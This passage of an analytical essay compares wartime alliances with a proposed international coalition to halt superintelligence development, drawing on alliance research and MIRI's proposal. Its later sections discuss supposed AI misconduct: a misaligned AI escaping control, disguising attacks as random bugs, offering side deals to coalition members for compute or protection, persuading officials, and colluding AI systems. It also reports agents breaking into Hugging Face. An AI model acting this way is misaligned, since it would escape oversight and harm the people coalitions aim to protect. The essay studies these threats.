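A threat can also fade by becoming milder. Members then suffer less when they stop cooperating, so P rises. If P rises from 1 to 2, the minimum s rises from 0.56 to 0.74, and a coalition whose members estimate s at 0.6 can no longer rely on the fear of punishment. In each case, members act on their own estimates, so a coalition can break up when a danger only seems to have passed, as one from AI might, just as it can after a real victory.

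The formula also fits the wartime Allies in early 1945, when Germany was about to lose and had little to offer a deserter. If T is 3.5 and the other numbers stay the same, s only needs to be about 0.22.

All of this assumes that the relationship ends with the threat. Suppose instead that members can still cooperate in some smaller way, such as trading or sharing bases, and that a member who cheats would lose this too. If the smaller cooperation is worth 0.25 a round and d is 0.9, it is worth 2.25 in total from the next round on. That is more than the 2 a member gains by cheating, so the coalition could hold even in what everyone knew was the threat's last round. The smaller cooperation must itself be sustainable, which it is as long as nobody gains more than 2.25 by cheating on it. Even modest reasons to deal with each other later therefore make members much safer partners.

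### How long alliances have lasted

Defensive alliances have tended to last longer in recent times. Duffield puts their average duration at 8.7 years for the half-century after 1815 and 17.7 years for the half-century after 1945. Purely defensive alliances lasted 15.1 years on average, compared with 8.2 years for those that also had an offensive purpose. Major wars ended many alliances of both kinds. Only two of about 40 alliances from before 1870 survived the wars of German unification, and only two of those in force before the First World War survived it.

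These averages don't show how many alliances ended because a threat had faded. In *Alliance History and the Future NATO*, Warren (2010), an American army colonel working at the Brookings Institution think tank, listed 63 major military alliances from the previous 500 years, 47 of which had disbanded. A member's defeat or collapse contributed to 45 percent of the endings, diverging interests to 32 percent, the disappearance of the threat to 21 percent and broken agreements to 9 percent. The figures add up to more than 100 because some alliances ended for more than one reason.

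Warren concludes that 66 percent of the alliances ended because the threat changed. He counts alliances that were defeated as well as those that lost their threat, reasoning that one side's defeat removes the other side's enemy. But the defeated alliances did not break up because their own threat had faded, so only the 21 percent that lost their threat bear directly on what happens when a threat fades.

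Some of those cases are doubtful too. Warren codes both the Franco-Russian alliance and the Triple Entente of Britain, France and Russia as ending in 1917 because they lost their threat. But Germany was still fighting all three countries for most of that year, and Russia left the war because of a revolution. The table also has more obvious errors, such as a French alliance with India that begins in 1480 and ends with Napoleon's defeat. Warren also codes NATO as having lost its threat while listing it as still in existence.

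Warren reports that multilateral alliances, whose members promote shared security interests without promising to defend each other, were the most durable kind, lasting 41.1 years on average, but their median was only 17 years. A single alliance between France and the Ottoman Empire, which Warren counts as lasting 250 years, accounts for about 11 of the 41 years in that average.

Even with better coding, a list of reasons for collapse would have a more basic weakness, because it leaves out how many alliances lost their threat and survived. Learning whether fading threats end alliances requires comparing alliances whose threat faded with those whose threat did not.

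### Why states break their treaties

*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) covers 304 two-member alliances that began between 1816 and 1989. Those that had ended lasted 9.3 years on average. Only 47 ran until they had served their purpose or reached their agreed end, and another 33 ended because a member lost its independence. In 105 cases a member violated the treaty or withdrew early, and in 75 the members replaced their main obligations with different ones. So in about 59 percent of the 304 alliances, at least one government chose to end the alliance early.

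To measure the threat to each member, Leeds and Savun added up the power of its neighbours and of the major powers, leaving out its allies and states with similar foreign policies. They then estimated how various changes affected the risk, in any given year, that a surviving alliance would end early:

| What happened | Increase in the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| The outside threat to a member fell by more than 30 percent | 62 percent |
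| A member's international power changed by more than 10 percent | 88 percent |
| A member's political institutions changed | 53 percent |
| A member formed a new alliance with an outside state | 226 percent |

A 62 percent increase in the yearly risk is substantial, but many alliances would still survive. If the risk were normally 5 percent, about 60 percent of alliances would survive for ten years, compared with about 43 percent at the higher risk. The estimate also depends on the 30 percent cut-off. With other cut-offs, Leeds and Savun still found more early endings when a threat fell, but the result was no longer statistically significant. They think the very large figure for new alliances is probably misleading, because a state already unhappy with its ally may look for another.

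Alliances that also covered non-military matters, such as trade or territorial settlements, were 62 percent less likely to end in a violation. This is as the repeated game predicts, since members have less reason to cheat when they could also lose their other dealings with each other. The risk of violation was also lower for democracies, and for alliances between one major and one minor power.

Leeds and Savun found more violations among alliances whose treaties required peacetime military coordination, such as joint commands or shared bases. They had expected these alliances to be harder to break, and had no clear explanation for the result. It casts some doubt on the idea that institutions will hold a coalition together. However, the treaty requirements may differ from what the allies later built, and the study left out alliances with more than two members, including NATO.

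Political change within a member can also lead it to leave. According to *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, non-democratic governments in two-member alliances between 1919 and 2001 tended to break them early after a change in the social groups that supported their leaders, while such changes made no difference in democracies.

### Why some alliances outlive their purpose

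Stephen Walt, who developed balance-of-threat theory, lists a change in the threat first among the causes of alliance collapse in *Why Alliances Endure or Collapse* (1997). The enemy may weaken or seem less aggressive, a member may grow strong enough to protect itself, or a partner may become the greater danger. Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece defeated Turkey together in the First Balkan War but were fighting each other soon after the peace of May 1913.

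An alliance can also collapse while its enemy is as dangerous as ever. Members may decide that their partners are too weak to save them, as Prussia and Spain did when they left the coalition against revolutionary France after French victories in 1794 and 1795. They may doubt that their partners are willing to fight at all. Or politicians may find that attacking the alliance wins them support at home. In the mid-1980s, New Zealand's government refused entry to American warships unless Washington certified that they carried no nuclear weapons, which effectively ended New Zealand's part in ANZUS, its alliance with Australia and the United States. Walt notes that this tends to happen when members lose little by leaving, and New Zealand could expect the United States to stay in the Pacific anyway.

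Walt gives five reasons why an alliance may outlive its purpose:

- A strong leader pays more than its share or punishes members that stray.
- Members fear that dropping one ally would make the others doubt them.
- Groups inside a country, such as arms buyers in the military or an ethnic lobby, benefit from the alliance.
- The alliance has built institutions that are useful, or that employ people who want to keep them.
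- Members share political values or, much more rarely, have come to see themselves as one community.

Some of these reasons keep an alliance going because it is still useful, while others can keep it going after it has become a burden. It is hard to tell from outside which kind is sustaining an alliance. Walt compares an ageing alliance to Oscar Wilde's Dorian Gray, who looks young while his portrait decays. The allies may not notice how far their interests have drifted apart if ministers still meet and issue statements on schedule and nobody asks the allies to do anything difficult. Walt illustrates his list of plausible mechanisms with historical examples, and Leeds and Savun rightly call this evidence anecdotal.

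### NATO after the Soviet Union

NATO is the main case in this debate. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance it faced, dissolved in 1991, and the Soviet Union broke up at the end of that year. The realists John Mearsheimer and Kenneth Waltz had predicted in 1990 and 1993 that NATO would sooner or later fall apart without a compelling outside threat. By 2012, as Duffield recounts, it had instead admitted 12 new members and conducted operations in Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Libya.

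NATO has now existed for almost as long without the Soviet Union as it did with it. Mearsheimer and Waltz gave little reason to expect that, though their prediction is hard to refute because it had no date. Warren was still warning in 2010, citing history, that NATO would break unless its members regained confidence in each other.

Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, explains NATO's survival by the assets it had built, meaning its rules, procedures and joint capabilities. An alliance's assets may be specific to one purpose or useful for many. Wallander illustrates this with the American navy, whose bases in the western Pacific are worth keeping only if there is an opponent nearby, while an aircraft carrier can go wherever it is needed. When a threat disappears, members will abandon the assets that were useful only against it and find new uses for the general ones,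 because adapting an institution is easier than building a new one.

NATO had many general assets, including a permanent council, habits of sharing information and an integrated command through which officers of many countries planned together. It also had assets for managing mistrust between its members. A country that plans its defence jointly with its neighbours cannot easily prepare to attack them, which reassured other Europeans when Germany reunified in 1990. Walt, who is otherwise sceptical of institutions, thinks the United States and its partners could not have fought the 1991 Gulf War without NATO's facilities, and that the 1995 intervention in Bosnia also relied on them.

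Wallander's theory improves on the simpler claim that institutions survive because they are hard to replace. As Wallander says, it is too easy to decide afterwards that members must have valued an institution because they kept it. An analyst can avoid this by classifying an institution's assets first and then checking which ones the members kept. But Wallander published the theory a decade after the Soviet collapse, when the outcome was already known.

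The Warsaw Pact disappeared within two years of the fall of the Berlin Wall, even though Warren rates its bureaucracy as highly developed, the same rating as NATO's. The Soviet Union had held the pact together by force, invading Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and most members left as soon as Moscow stopped enforcing their loyalty. An elaborate organisation evidently does not save an alliance that its members want to leave. Duffield also finds little sign that NATO's officials, whose jobs depended on the alliance, had much influence on their governments' decisions to keep it.

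Thies (2009) argues in *Why NATO Endures* that NATO has survived because its members are democracies. In this account, the members of older alliances were rivals who feared each other and left when they found a better offer. Democracies quarrel but do not fear one another, and a government that cannot get its way can wait for its ally to elect a new leader. Elected leaders also do not want voters to blame them for wrecking NATO. Observers wrongly declared that NATO would not survive the disputes over Suez in 1956, France's withdrawal from the joint command in the 1960s and a Soviet gas pipeline in the 1980s.

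ANZUS is a problem for this argument, because New Zealand, Australia and the United States were all democracies. Their shared values did not stop a popular anti-nuclear policy from ending military cooperation between New Zealand and the United States. Walt sees similar limits to collective identity, because politicians owe their careers to their own voters and will usually put them ahead of an "Atlantic community" when the two conflict. Democracy may well make a coalition easier to repair, as Leeds and Savun's figures on violations suggest, but its members still need a reason to do so.

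Walt argues that NATO survived its first years without an enemy mainly because of American leadership. The United States came out of the Cold War far stronger than its allies and was used to leading them, so it kept paying most of the costs. Wallander objects that American power cannot explain the wider pattern, because the European Union also became stronger in the 1990s even though Washington was at best indifferent to it. That shows that Europeans could develop institutions without American help, but not that they could have kept NATO, which depended on American forces. The American treaties with Japan and South Korea also survived the Cold War with much less developed institutions than NATO's, which supports Walt's explanation, although those allies had North Korea and a rising China to fear.

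Another possible explanation is that no new danger divided the members. Victorious coalitions often break up because a new danger puts former partners on opposite sides. After 1945 the Soviet Union became that danger, and the western Allies needed West Germany against it. After 1991 no comparable power appeared to make France or Italy look for different protectors. Keeping NATO required little of its members, even if they no longer needed it much. The high risk that Leeds and Savun found for alliances whose members had taken new partners fits this explanation, although dissatisfaction may have come before the new partnerships.

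The old threat had not gone completely, either. Russia kept by far the largest nuclear arsenal in Europe, and nobody could be sure what it would want in twenty years. An alliance can be worth keeping as insurance. If it costs 1 unit a year to maintain and 30 to rebuild in an emergency, keeping it is cheaper as long as the danger returns within 30 years on average. Poland and the Baltic states saw NATO as insurance when they joined. In 2010, according to Warren, most western members still regarded Russia as difficult but potentially useful, and thought that treating it as an enemy was bad for European security.

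All of these explanations fit the outcome, so NATO is a poor test for choosing between them. Duffield points out that scholars developed some of them with NATO in mind, and warns against generalising from such an unusual alliance. The best-supported view combines two of them, that NATO's command structure was useful to its members in the Balkans and elsewhere, and that the United States was willing to keep paying for it. Neither would probably have been enough to hold NATO together if a new enemy had divided the members or if Russia had become a reliable partner.

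### From Crimea to Greenland

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022, which gave NATO an enemy again. Finland joined the alliance in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, bringing it to 32 members. Both had stayed out throughout the Cold War. The realist prediction therefore had about 23 years to come true before the threat returned in 2014.

NATO members' defence spending followed the threat much more closely than their membership did. In the 1990s most of them cut their armed forces, and the United States reduced its troops in Europe from more than 300,000 to about 100,000. In 2014 only three members spent at least 2 percent of GDP on defence. By NATO's estimate, every member with armed forces reached that level in 2025. In June 2025 the allies set a target of 5 percent by 2035, including 1.5 percent for related items such as roads and cyber security,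 though Spain said it could meet its obligations with much less.

Fear of Russia was one cause, and doubt about the United States was another. Donald Trump had said repeatedly that the United States might not defend allies who spent too little on defense. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European allies to make Denmark give up Greenland, then dropped the threat after talks with NATO's secretary general. Denmark had lost more than 40 soldiers fighting alongside the Americans in Afghanistan. Walt had predicted in 1997 that European doubts about the American commitment would grow once the Soviet Union was gone. They did, and they persisted after the Russian threat returned.

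Other NATO members have mostly stayed and spent more despite these doubts, which suggests that American leadership isn't all that holds the alliance together. They may fear Russia, fear that the United States will abandon them, or hope to persuade it to stay. All three motives lead to higher defense budgets, so the budgets can't show which is strongest.

### Staying in and turning up

A treaty can survive without committing its members to much. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the mutual-defence clause, obliges each ally to take only "such action as it deems necessary", so a government could claim to have complied whether it sent an army or only a message of sympathy.

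The allies invoked Article 5 for the first time after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and NATO took command of the international force in Afghanistan in 2003. Many members sent troops but set limits, known as caveats, on where they could go and whether they could fight. General Henri Bentégeat, a former head of the French armed forces, complained that these rules hampered commanders and increased the risk to their soldiers. In 2008 Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, worried that NATO was splitting into allies willing to fight and die and allies who were not. He made a similar complaint about Libya in 2011, when every member had approved the operation but fewer than half were taking part, and fewer than a third in the air strikes.

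In the years after 1991, NATO did best on the easiest of the four tests of cohesion, keeping all its members. Most of them cut what they paid, and many carried out joint decisions only in part. The record on side deals is mixed. After Russia took Crimea, NATO members in the European Union kept renewing their joint sanctions, but the German government also backed a second gas pipeline from Russia under the Baltic Sea, over the objections of Poland and the Baltic states. Germany halted the project only in February 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

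Afghanistan and Libya were optional wars for most members, so their reluctance there does not prove that they would fail to defend Estonia. Nor does their help for Ukraine prove that they would defend Estonia, because Ukraine is not a member and none of them has had to fight Russia for it. Higher defence budgets are also inconclusive, since a country may rearm because it trusts its allies or because it has stopped trusting them. Poland, which spent more than 4 percent of its output on defence in 2025, has reason to prepare to fight with or without its allies.

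## How a misaligned AI differs from an enemy state as a common threat

Poland and its allies agree that the danger they face comes from Russia. Members of a coalition against misaligned AI would be building the threat themselves, might disagree about whether it exists, and could hope to profit from it. MIRI still thinks wartime coalitions are a good model for an agreement to halt work on superintelligence.

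### MIRI's argument

*The Coalition*, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025, defines a defensive military coalition as one that forms to defeat an urgent external threat. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rivals, and even enemies at war with each other, have often formed such coalitions.
2. Superintelligence is at least as serious a threat as Nazi Germany was, because it could permanently end human civilisation.
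3. Deterrence will not work, because some powerful states or companies want the wealth and power that superintelligence promises, whatever the risk.
4. Societies that want to survive must therefore defeat the threat, by making it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence with unsafe methods.
5. The cost is bearable. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 percent of its annual output, and a halt should cost much less.
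6. The United States and China should therefore put their rivalry second and lead a halt.

MIRI does not assume that everyone accepts the second premise. In the world it considers plausible, either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate.

Seven historical coalitions support the first premise, from the Greek cities that fought Persia between 481 and 479 BC to the campaign against Islamic State, in which the United States and Iran fought the same enemy in Iraq. These cases are good evidence that deep rivalry does not rule out a coalition. We cannot tell from them how often a grave threat unites rivals, because the list leaves out cases where rivals failed to unite, such as Britain, France and the Soviet Union, which did not agree on an alliance against Germany in the summer of 1939.

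Some of the seven also held together less well than the list suggests. MIRI dates China's Second United Front to 1946, although its joint command had effectively ended by 1941. Venice and Spain destroyed most of the Ottoman fleet at Lepanto in 1571, but the Ottomans rebuilt it within a year. Venice made a separate peace with them in 1573, as Russia did with Germany in 1918.

These cases also count against the essay's claim that "Coalitions only last so long as their threat does", since Venice and Russia left while the threat remained, and NATO outlasted the Soviet Union. Coalition members start planning for the aftermath while they are still fighting, as the Allies did at the 1944 Bretton Woods conference on the world's financial system. A halt would need even more such planning, because its purpose is to give researchers time to make superintelligence safe, and it would end once they had.

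MIRI concedes that a critic could say the threat is not clear, external or defeatable. It replies that the threat will become clearer with time, and suggests thinking of advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center", which a reader can picture as a hostile foreign power that could be defeated. That reply is weak because the data centre would belong to a member of the coalition, so it would not be foreign.

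### Members build the threat themselves

An AI system that escapes control could come from any member's data centre, so a coalition against it would have to work like collective security. MIRI's proposed halt reflects this. Nuclear nonproliferation efforts mostly try to keep weapons from additional states, but the halt would also apply to superpowers and the largest companies, and would restrict research as well as finished systems.

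A loyal member of a coalition against misaligned AI contributes mainly by not training a more capable model. Its partners cannot easily see this restraint, whereas wartime allies can see an army or a shipment of trucks.

Each additional developer also adds risk. Suppose, for illustration, that every developer has a 1 percent chance each year of losing control of a dangerous system. With ten developers whose chances are independent, everyone faces a yearly risk of nearly 10 percent. De Jaegher and Hoyer mention a similar danger, a nuclear accident that harms several neighbouring countries. One country's precautions protect its neighbours too, but only against accidents at its own plants. In their defence game, this is a blind threat, which encourages free riding.

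Coalition members that build a threat can also stop building it. Developers and governments could prevent a dangerous AI system by agreeing not to train it, as long as the agreement covered everyone able to train it and they could check on each other. The Allies had no such option, since an agreement among themselves could not abolish the German army. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on one such plan for AI in July. It calls for a deal between all major world powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would advance over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

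### The threat is also a prize

Allies often hope to gain territory from a defeated enemy, but they rarely hope to take over its army. A superintelligence that obeyed its owner, by contrast, might bring enormous wealth and military power. A coalition member that expects to control it will therefore want to keep developing it, and may think its more cautious partners are throwing away the greatest opportunity in history.

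Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a halt is worth 10 to each member. A member that secretly continues gets 40 if it keeps control of the resulting system. If it loses control, everyone gets 0. It expects to do better by continuing if it thinks its chance of keeping control is above 25 percent. It would therefore continue even if it thought it had a 70 percent chance of losing control, because it counts its own loss but not anyone else's.

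The most confident member can also decide the outcome for everyone. If each of ten members has an independent 10 percent chance of badly overestimating its ability to keep control, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will. In wartime coalitions, an overconfident ally's reckless offensive rarely destroyed all the others.

A reader commenting on MIRI's essay suggested that even states confident that AI can be controlled might support a universal ban, because they would also fear an AI system that obeys a rival government.

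In the example, this works when members are evenly matched. If two racing members have an even chance of finishing first and the loser gets nothing, racing is worth only half as much as before. A member would then prefer racing to a halt only if it were more than 50 percent sure of keeping control. A member that is far ahead has much less reason to stop.

The same commenter hopes that the United States and China will cooperate as the United States and Russia did to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. Each could promise to share the benefits of AI with its allies in return for their restraint. Such a coalition might be fairly stable, because both countries would benefit from it. But both could continue building the systems that MIRI wants to prevent.

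### Members disagree about the danger

An enemy state can also be hard to read, and governments misjudged Hitler's aims for years. But his invasion of Poland ended most of the argument in Britain and France while they could still fight. MIRI hopes the danger from AI will also become clear enough in time for governments to act. It might, but there is no guarantee that convincing evidence will arrive before a disaster does.

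A member that thinks the danger is exaggerated is a less reliable partner. In the defence game, if its doubt leads it to value the shared resource at 7 instead of 10, it must be 86 percent sure that its partner will contribute before it contributes itself, up from 60 percent. The convinced member can foresee this, so it has less reason to rely on the doubter and may stop contributing too.

Even members who agree that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be terrible may not know how capable a system has to be before it becomes dangerous. An AI company is then in the same position as the groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiment that did not know the danger point and failed to cooperate. The company can argue that one more model will probably be harmless, and it may be right about each model until it builds a dangerous one.

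Members could set their own limit, such as a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model, well below the level at which they expect trouble. They would then have a known target without having to agree on where the real danger begins. An experiment by Jordan and colleagues offers some support for this, since participants gave as much to reach a random target as to beat a rival group.

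An agreed limit on computing power has weaknesses that a real danger point does not. Exceeding the limit causes no disaster by itself, so the members have to punish the violator. Better training methods could also make a system dangerous with less computing power, and the members would then have to negotiate a lower limit.

### The threat may act strategically

A misaligned AI might choose where to cause harm, as an enemy state does. In the defence game, an attacker's ability to choose its target helps the coalition. But De Jaegher and Hoyer show that such an attacker would do better by imitating an untargeted accident, because the members would then go back to free riding.

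Suppose a shared resource is worth 10 to each of two defenders, and an attack costs the attacker 5. The attacker also counts any value the defenders keep as a loss. If it always strikes the weaker side, the defenders may coordinate, say half the time. The attacker loses 20 when they coordinate and 5 when they do not, an average of 12.5. If it could commit to striking at random, neither would defend, and it would lose only the 5 cost of the attack.

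Nobody would believe an attacker's commitment to strike at random, because once it sees an undefended member, it will want to strike there. De Jaegher and Hoyer suggest that the attacker could openly choose not to acquire the means to observe defences, or hand the task to an agent whom it pays only for random attacks. They give the example of a competition authority trying to break up a price-fixing cartel. If the authority pays its staff to audit firms at random, each firm will rely on the others to be careful, and the cartel will become easier to catch. They suggest that terrorists may strike at random for the same reason, whereas other researchers had explained random attacks as a way of making everyone afraid.

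All of this depends on protection being expensive. If it is cheap, the attacker does better by choosing its targets.

AI failures could weaken a coalition in a similar way even if no system is plotting anything. When an AI agent deletes the wrong files or ignores an instruction, its developer usually treats the failure as a bug, and is usually right. But if coalition members saw every failure as an unrelated bug, they would have little reason to act together. Each company would fix its own product and leave expensive precautions to the others.

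De Jaegher and Hoyer's work fits this case best in the version where members do not know which kind of threat they face. In the earlier example, members fail to unite once they are more than 80 percent sure they are seeing accidents, so members that are 90 percent sure will not unite even if there is an attacker. This result concerns the members' beliefs and is not evidence that any AI system imitates bugs on purpose.

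A misaligned AI does give members a strong reason to investigate failures together. In the model, a government with convincing proof of an attacker should publish it when people think an accident is by far the most likely explanation, because cooperation then becomes possible. Outside investigators published findings of this sort after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Others must be able to check the evidence, because a government that wants cooperation also has a reason to invent an attacker.

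The coalition may not hold even if everyone recognises that the threat is strategic. In his 2017 model, De Jaegher compared hardship of fixed severity with hardship that depends on an enemy's choices. When the enemy could choose, greater danger encouraged cooperation only if members' efforts depended very little on each other. AI safety may be close to the opposite case, since one careless developer could undo the work of all the others. Hoyer and De Jaegher found that an enemy can also break up a network, because it will target any link that only one player was willing to form. An AI company that shared safety information with rivals who offered nothing in return might face the same problem.

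### The threat could offer side deals

A misaligned AI might offer one member of a coalition a separate bargain, much as Hitler offered Stalin part of Poland in 1939. It might offer a company a profitable discovery, or a government a military advantage, in return for computing power or protection from the rest of the coalition. No AI is publicly known to have made such a bargain, so this argument rests on reasoning and analogy.

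In a hypothetical example, five members are holding back a dangerous system, and each gets a payoff of 10 as long as all of them refuse to deal with it. If one accepts an offer from the system, the system escapes and the other four get 0. The member that accepted gets 30 if the system keeps its promise and 0 if it doesn't. A member that is certain the others will refuse should accept only if it thinks the system is more than one-third likely to keep its promise.

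If the member thinks each of the other four is only 80 percent likely to refuse, the chance that all four refuse is 41 percent, and refusing is worth about 4 instead of 10. The member should then accept if it thinks the AI is more than 14 percent likely to keep its word. So a member that deeply distrusts the AI may still take the offer, because it also distrusts its partners.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has pointed out that the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the early sixteenth century relied heavily on local allies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. For the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

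Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, allied with some Inca generals and ruled through puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, used local conflicts to help seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo draws the lesson that a struggle over AI might set people with AI advisers against people without them, rather than humans against robots, and that the advisers might end up ruling everyone.

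These conquests illustrate how a newcomer can exploit old rivalries, but they are not evidence about AI. Kokotajlo says so, and adds that he is not a historian. Readers of his post objected that epidemics had weakened the Aztecs and Incas. He replied that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success.

When the people of Tlaxcala joined Cortés against the Aztecs, they saw the Aztec empire as a powerful and familiar enemy and the Spanish as a few hundred strangers. Their choice was not obviously foolish at the time. A government that fears its neighbour more than it fears an AI system could reason the same way.

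*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from 2025, describes both kinds of bargain. American intelligence officials worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign power for protection. In one of the two endings, the United States and China sign a peace agreement that is really a compromise between their AI systems, which share control and eventually kill almost everyone. In a later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leading American company has two competitors only a month behind, which would mean more AI systems and more companies for them to bargain with.

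*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that humans would fail if they tried to play misaligned AI systems off against each other. It compares humans to a tribe caught between two colonial powers. The colonisers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they understand each other better and meet more often, so they can use the tribe's offers as bargaining chips and reach a deal without it. A commenter replies that partly aligned systems would more naturally side with humanity, much as the democracies sided with each other against Germany and Japan. Both arguments are speculative, and which is more plausible depends on how well developers have aligned their systems.

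The main obstacle to a side deal with the AI is making its promise believable. A state that betrays an ally usually has to live with neighbours who remember it. An AI system that had taken control might need nothing more from the people who helped it, and a sensible government would know that. The AI could avoid this problem by delivering its side of the deal first, because a discovery that a company has already received is useful whatever the system does next. Coalition members could protect themselves by promising to report every approach to the others, as Churchill and Truman reported Himmler's offer in 1945.

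### The threat could persuade members

Enemy states have long used propaganda, but an AI system can hold a separate conversation with each official, and many officials already ask such systems for advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants on the receiving end.

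In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. Ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points compared with a chat about an unrelated subject. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then spent eight hours practising with the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have written in their place, but it was still more persuasive than they were.

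The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

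When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

This is strong evidence that AI systems can out-argue skilled strangers by text, but much weaker evidence that they could split a coalition. The participants had little at stake, while a minister or chief executive has advisers and rivals, and a career to protect. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test politicians, experienced negotiators, or people who already knew and trusted each other. The AI systems also argued for positions the researchers gave them, rather than pursuing aims of their own.

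A temporary effect could still matter if it came while members were deciding whether to renew an agreement. An official who consults an AI system every day may also be easier to influence than someone who talks to it once, but the experiments did not test repeated conversations. Even the suspicion of influence could damage the coalition, because if one government suddenly decided that the danger was exaggerated, its partners might wonder whether an AI system had persuaded it.

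The result for slower AI suggests that, as a precaution, members could make joint decisions in person, after people have had enough time to check the main claims. Producing arguments quickly would then give nobody an advantage. Persuasive AI could also help the coalition by explaining a real danger to a member that doubted it, though that member would have good reason to ask who had chosen the arguments.

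### Success can make the danger seem gone

Members of a coalition can still see an enemy army after they have deterred it. If they prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI system, they will have no such system to observe, and may conclude that there was never any danger. Similarly, after companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that might have failed at the start of 2000, little went wrong, and many people decided that the warnings had been exaggerated.

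The members that doubt the safeguards most have the most reason to conclude from a quiet period that the danger is low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members see a 50 percent chance that unrestrained advanced AI would cause a disaster within ten years. They adopt safeguards, and ten years pass without a disaster. A member that was sure the safeguards would work has learned nothing about the danger and still puts it at 50 percent. A member that gave the safeguards only a 10 percent chance of working now puts the danger at about 9 percent, because it thinks a dangerous AI would probably have caused a disaster despite them. It will want to abolish the safeguards, even though they may have prevented one.

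An agreement can last even after it succeeds in reducing a threat. The 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer remains in force even though the layer is recovering. Complying with it became cheap because industry found affordable substitutes. But a halt on AI would probably become more expensive every year, as computer chips improved and members gave up larger profits.

The coalition would therefore need evidence of danger that did not depend on a disaster. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason. AI developers could test their systems under controlled conditions and publish the failures, and members could ask independent experts to repeat the tests. Continued failures would be a reason to keep the safeguards, while a permanent end to them would be some evidence that researchers had solved the problem. MIRI wants the halt to end once the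 problem is solved.

### Whether a non-human threat would unite people more widely

Most of these differences make a coalition harder to hold together, but one possible difference would make it easier. In 1987 President Reagan remarked to the United Nations "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if aliens threatened the world. *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?* suggests that an unaligned AI might be that alien threat. A threat to all humans could put Americans and Chinese people in the same "we", whereas an alliance against a state always leaves out that state and its friends.

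Wendt's theory of collective identity allows for a common threat that is not a state. De Jaegher's survey of common-enemy effects also includes nature as a possible common enemy. De Jaegher and Hoyer cite sociological research suggesting that natural disasters increase cohesion. But the title of one study they cite, on an Arizona wildfire, calls fire a "galvanizing and fragmenting influence on communities", so a natural danger can evidently also divide people.

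Diseases are probably the closest real test of how states cooperate against a threat that isn't another state, and the results are mixed. The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox and donated large amounts of vaccine, and an American doctor led the campaign from 1966. The last natural case occurred in 1977. But when COVID-19 spread in early 2020, dozens of governments restricted exports of masks and other medical supplies. The two superpowers had a working smallpox vaccine and were not competing for it, while governments in 2020 wanted the same scarce supplies. Advanced AI looks more like the COVID-19 case, because states are competing for the chips and engineers needed to build it.

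Psychological evidence that a shared threat unites people is stronger when the threat is a human opponent. De Jaegher and Hoyer describe a 1994 experiment by Bornstein and Ben-Yossef in which people were twice as likely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when their group was competing with another. They also mention Fritz Heider's theory that two enemies who share a third enemy feel uncomfortable about hurting each other, because doing so helps the third. An AI system might unite people in this way if they saw it as an opponent with interests of its own, but probably not if they saw it as a faulty product. No experiment seems to have tested whether a non-human threat makes people from rival countries identify with each other.

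A misaligned AI would also be much less foreign than Reagan's aliens. An American or Chinese company would have built it, and millions of people might already rely on it at work. When it caused harm, many people would probably blame the country it came from, which would divide humanity along national lines.

If the strongest countries did unite, weaker ones might suffer. *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?* warns that Washington might stop pressing China over Taiwan or Tibet, or Russia over Ukraine, to keep them in an agreement on AI. The post does not show that this is likely, but Churchill and Stalin made a similar bargain over Romania and Greece in 1944 without consulting either country.

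## What has held AI developers together, and what divides them

The leading AI companies began cooperating on safety before any of them had a serious accident. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Amazon and Meta later joined. Its members share safety research and, since 2025, have also shared information about threats and weaknesses in their models. This sharing is useful to all of them and doesn't require any of them to slow development.

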